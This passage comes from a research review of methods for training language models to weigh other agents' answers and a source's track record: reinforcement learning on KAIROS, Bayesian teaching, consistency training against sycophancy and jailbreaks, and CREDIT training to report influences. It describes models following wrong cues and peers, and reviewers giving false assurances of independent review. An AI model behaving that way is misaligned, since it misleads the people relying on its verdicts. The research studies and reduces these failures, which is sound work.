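Song and colleagues compared several ways to improve five small and mid-sized Qwen and Llama models on KAIROS, their quiz with other players. They prompted the models either to be confident and critical of other players or to reconsider their first answers. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to reproduce correct answers written in a fixed template. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and let the models reason freely.

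With other players' answers in the prompt, average accuracy was 44.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 48.2% with the prompt to reconsider, 52.4% with the prompt to be confident, and 60.7% with the best version of reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to follow the group. It raised the share of wrong answers they corrected by 6.6 percentage points, but lowered the share of correct answers they kept by 16.3 points. When the other players gave the right answer, Llama 3.2-3B corrected 94.5% of its mistakes after fine-tuning, up from 44.1% before. When the other players gave a plausible wrong answer, fine-tuned models could do worse than before. Reinforcement learning preserved the improvement in corrections and brought the share of correct answers kept to within a percentage point of the untrained models' share.

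Song and colleagues also measured robustness, the relative change in accuracy when other players' answers appear in the prompt. The best version of reinforcement learning scored 65.6% alone and 60.7% with other players, a relative fall of 7.5%. Training without those answers often improved accuracy but made this fall larger, as did training only on questions the model had found difficult.

A fall in robustness doesn't always mean that a model has become easier to mislead. If p is its accuracy alone, R the share of correct answers it keeps and U the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

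accuracy with others = p × R + (1 − p) × U

Suppose R is 75% and U is 35%. A model that is right 50% of the time alone is right 55% of the time after seeing other players' answers. If training raises its accuracy alone to 65% but leaves R and U unchanged, seeing those answers lowers its accuracy to 61%. The model responds to the other players exactly as before, but it starts with more correct answers to lose. R and U are therefore better evidence of what training changed than the change in accuracy after seeing other players' answers.

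KAIROS also gives a model little reason to use the history, because it chooses the players' new answers independently of how often those players agreed with the model before. In the adversarial version of Epistemic Context Learning, the history predicts perfectly who will be right. A model rewarded for correct answers would learn to ignore the history if trained on KAIROS and to follow it if trained on the adversarial data. Neither dataset would teach it how far to trust a source that is right 95% of the time.

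### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

Bayes' rule specifies how far to trust such a source, so a developer can use it to write the training examples. Qiu, Sha and colleagues tried this with flight recommendations in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025; published in Nature Communications in 2026). In each of five rounds, a simulated user chooses among three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one, then learns which the user preferred.

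Each of the 624 possible users has a fixed set of preferences, θ, which the assistant can't see. An ideal assistant starts by treating all 624 as equally likely and updates after each choice:

P(θ | all choices so far) ∝ P(latest choice | θ) × P(θ | earlier choices)

If the user picks a cheap flight with two stops over an expensive direct one, the assistant rules out every set of preferences that would have favoured the direct flight. It then recommends the best flight for the remaining sets of preferences.

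The researchers generated ten conversations per user and trained three open-weight models on them in two ways. One group learned to give the flight the user preferred, and the other learned to give the ideal assistant's guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows final-round accuracy for Gemma 2 9B, which they trained only on flights. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time on flights and hotels.

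| Task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the ideal assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The ideal assistant itself scored 81% on flights. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also learned more from its guesses than from the correct answers. One likely reason is that the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed, so the model can't fully predict it from the evidence available. The ideal assistant's guess depends only on that evidence.

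The trained models also improved from round to round with 500 real people, though less than with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match their stated preferences.

In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined how these models reach their recommendations. Gemma agreed with the ideal assistant 84% of the time after training on that assistant's guesses and 69% after training on correct answers. In both versions, simple linear formulas could partly recover the user's likely preferences from the model's internal values.

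The researchers then altered those values to represent a different preference and tested whether the recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. Averaged over the two kinds of case, the model trained on guesses was right 77% of the time, and the model trained on correct answers was right 52% of the time, close to chance. The second model had learned something about the user's preferences but used it less. When the researchers calculated the best flight directly from the preferences they had recovered, agreement with the ideal assistant rose by 9 points for the second model and only 2 for the first.

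Training on an ideal assistant's guesses clearly helps a model learn from a history. But nothing in the prompt besides the user's past choices bears on the answer. The task therefore has no equivalent of reading the patch, so it doesn't test whether a model would override a record. An ideal reviewer could supply training examples of overriding a record, with answers that combine a contributor's record with a check of known accuracy. The models were also small and several generations old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the benefit extends to larger models or to models trained to reason in words.

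Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the idea to many kinds of problem. A language model wrote almost 15,000 scenarios about sport, healthcare and other subjects, such as estimating an athlete's strength from a few match results. It then turned each scenario into a short program that states how the facts depend on one another, and running the program gave the probability of every possible answer from 0 to 100. Training minimised

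loss = −Σ pₖ log p̂ₖ

where pₖ is the program's probability for answer k and p̂ₖ is the model's. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the whole distribution, including its uncertainty.

Training made Llama 3 8B more accurate on scenarios with unfamiliar structures, and training on sport alone also improved its answers about healthcare. Training on the full distribution worked better than training on its average. The reference answers are only as good as the programs that compute them, and a language model wrote those programs. If a program assumes that an athlete's past results matter more than they do, the trained model will learn the same mistake.

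A good estimate doesn't guarantee a good decision. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on artificial data, weather forecasts and clinical notes with different rewards. Rewarding accurate probabilities improved the model's probabilities, but its decisions improved much less when it made them in a separate conversation. Rewarding good decisions improved the decisions but left the probabilities almost as inaccurate as before, which suggests that the model had learned a shortcut from evidence to action. Much of the improvement in decisions disappeared when the model had to state a probability first. Rewarding probabilities on half of the examples and decisions on the other half improved both. A developer who wants a reviewer to estimate the chance of a fault and then act on it should therefore reward both steps.

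### Training for the same verdict with and without a cue

Another approach is meant to remove a source's influence altogether. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to behave the same way whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question. The training target is the model's own answer to the prompt without the cue. One version trains the model to match its outputs across the two prompts, and another trains it to match its internal activations.

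A model trained this way could learn to check the cue or to ignore it, and both may fit the training pairs equally well. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), for example, the user's statement always promotes a wrong answer, so ignoring the user is always safe.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested which of the two happens. They applied four versions of consistency training to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,213 questions with a cue such as "I believe the answer is B". The cue was right in 239 of them. All four versions made the models follow wrong cues less.

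The researchers then took questions that a model got wrong on its own and added a cue naming either the correct answer or a different wrong answer. Before training, the models followed both kinds of cue more than half the time. After training, they followed both far less, and the drop was about as large for correct cues as for wrong ones. The two drops differed by −2 to +7 percentage points, depending on the method.

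Training a model to give the same verdict whoever the contributor is also removes the legitimate influence of track record. In the patch example, a flag from the ordinary check means a 32% chance of a fault for the trusted contributor and 90% for the unknown one. If the model must give the same figure for both, the best it can do is a compromise such as 61%, which is 29 points off each time. With the near-perfect check, the correct figures are 98% and 99.9%, so the same restriction adds almost no error. Consistency training therefore suits tasks with accurate checks and tasks that ask only what the code shows. It could also help in a pipeline that adds the record afterwards, if the program can't remove every trace of the author from the code.

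The experiment doesn't show how much consistency training would reduce a model's justified reliance on a source with a good record. About 20% of the training cues were right, roughly what random cues would achieve on questions with four or five options, so the model was right to learn to ignore them. A model that couldn't answer a question also had no obvious way to tell a right cue from a wrong one. That may be why the training mostly became weaker when Gupta and colleagues made the targets depend on whether the cue was right. A fairer test would tell the model that one source is right 90% of the time and another 20%, then measure whether the model still distinguishes them after training.

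The effect also depended on where the cue appeared. In training, the cue always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the harmful influence. A developer who trains a reviewer with the author's name at the top of the prompt should also test it with the name at the bottom.

All of these experiments train models to answer questions, and there seems to be no published equivalent for a judge that sees the same work with different histories attached. Such training could show the model each patch twice, once with a good track record and once with a poor one, and ask two questions each time. The target for "does the code show a fault?" would stay the same, while the target for "how probable is a fault?" would change with the record according to Bayes' rule. The model would then have to use the record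 only for the second question.

### Training a model to report what it relied on

Pairs of prompts can also teach a model to report what influenced its answer without removing that influence. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called CREDIT. The model answers a question that comes with a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool's output or another AI's answer, and ends with a line stating what it relied on. It then answers the same question four times without that information.

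The researchers counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer at first but at most once in the four later attempts without the information. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer in at least three of the later attempts, or never adopted it. They discarded cases in between. They then corrected the last line of the model's response to match and trained the model on the response with that one change.

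The score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of how often the model names information that was influential and how often it avoids naming information that wasn't. A model that always names the information, or never does, scores 50%. Eleven untrained frontier models scored between 50% and 66% on user suggestions. Nine mentioned an influential suggestion at most 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini mentioned it 71% of the time, but also mentioned 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so it scored only about 53%.

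CREDIT raised the scores of four small open-weight models to between 85% and 90%. A model trained instead to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning scored 74% in its reasoning and 50% in its final answer, which is the part a user reads. The four models' skill partly transferred to kinds of information they hadn't trained on, including claims of expertise. But training on user suggestions alone made the models less accurate about other sources.

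A reviewer with this training could report that its approval depended on another agent's verdict, and a program could then avoid counting the two as separate evidence. This would reduce false assurances of independent review, but the patch would still be unchecked. The trained models got about one statement in six wrong, mostly by confusing agreement with dependence.

### Sources whose reliability changes

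Of these methods, only Epistemic Context Learning has been tested with a source that was reliable and then failed, and it did badly. The change was sudden and limited to a single question, and the models had not been trained on such changes. Zhou, Song and colleagues warn that models may rely too heavily on a peer that later fails or becomes compromised, and they leave gradual or repeated changes to future work.

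In Bayesian teaching, the user's preferences never change. Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced some of the user's choices with random ones. One random choice did not significantly change how often the trained models agreed with the ideal assistant, but three lowered it. However, a user who sometimes chooses at random still has the same preferences, so the best response is to give each choice less weight. If the preferences had really changed, the model should instead discount all the choices made before the change. The consistency and CREDIT experiments gave the models no record of a source's past performance, so they can't show how a model would respond if such a record changed.

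An ideal Bayesian can allow for change, so it could also supply training examples that include it. Suppose a source is either good, with 5% of its results wrong, or poor, with 50% wrong, and a reviewer is 99% sure that it is good. Two wrong results in a row each divide the odds by 10, which takes them from 99 to 1 down to about 1 to 1. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance before each result that someone has replaced the source with a new one, which is equally likely to be good or poor. Before each result, the reviewer would calculate

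new confidence = 0.95 × old confidence + 0.05 × 0.5

This lowers the reviewer's confidence that the source is good from 99% to 96.6% before the first wrong result, and that result lowers it to 74%. The second lowers it to 21%, compared with 50% for a reviewer who assumes that sources never change. A model that learned from the first reviewer's estimates would abandon a failing source sooner, but it would also be quicker to abandon a good source after two unlucky results.
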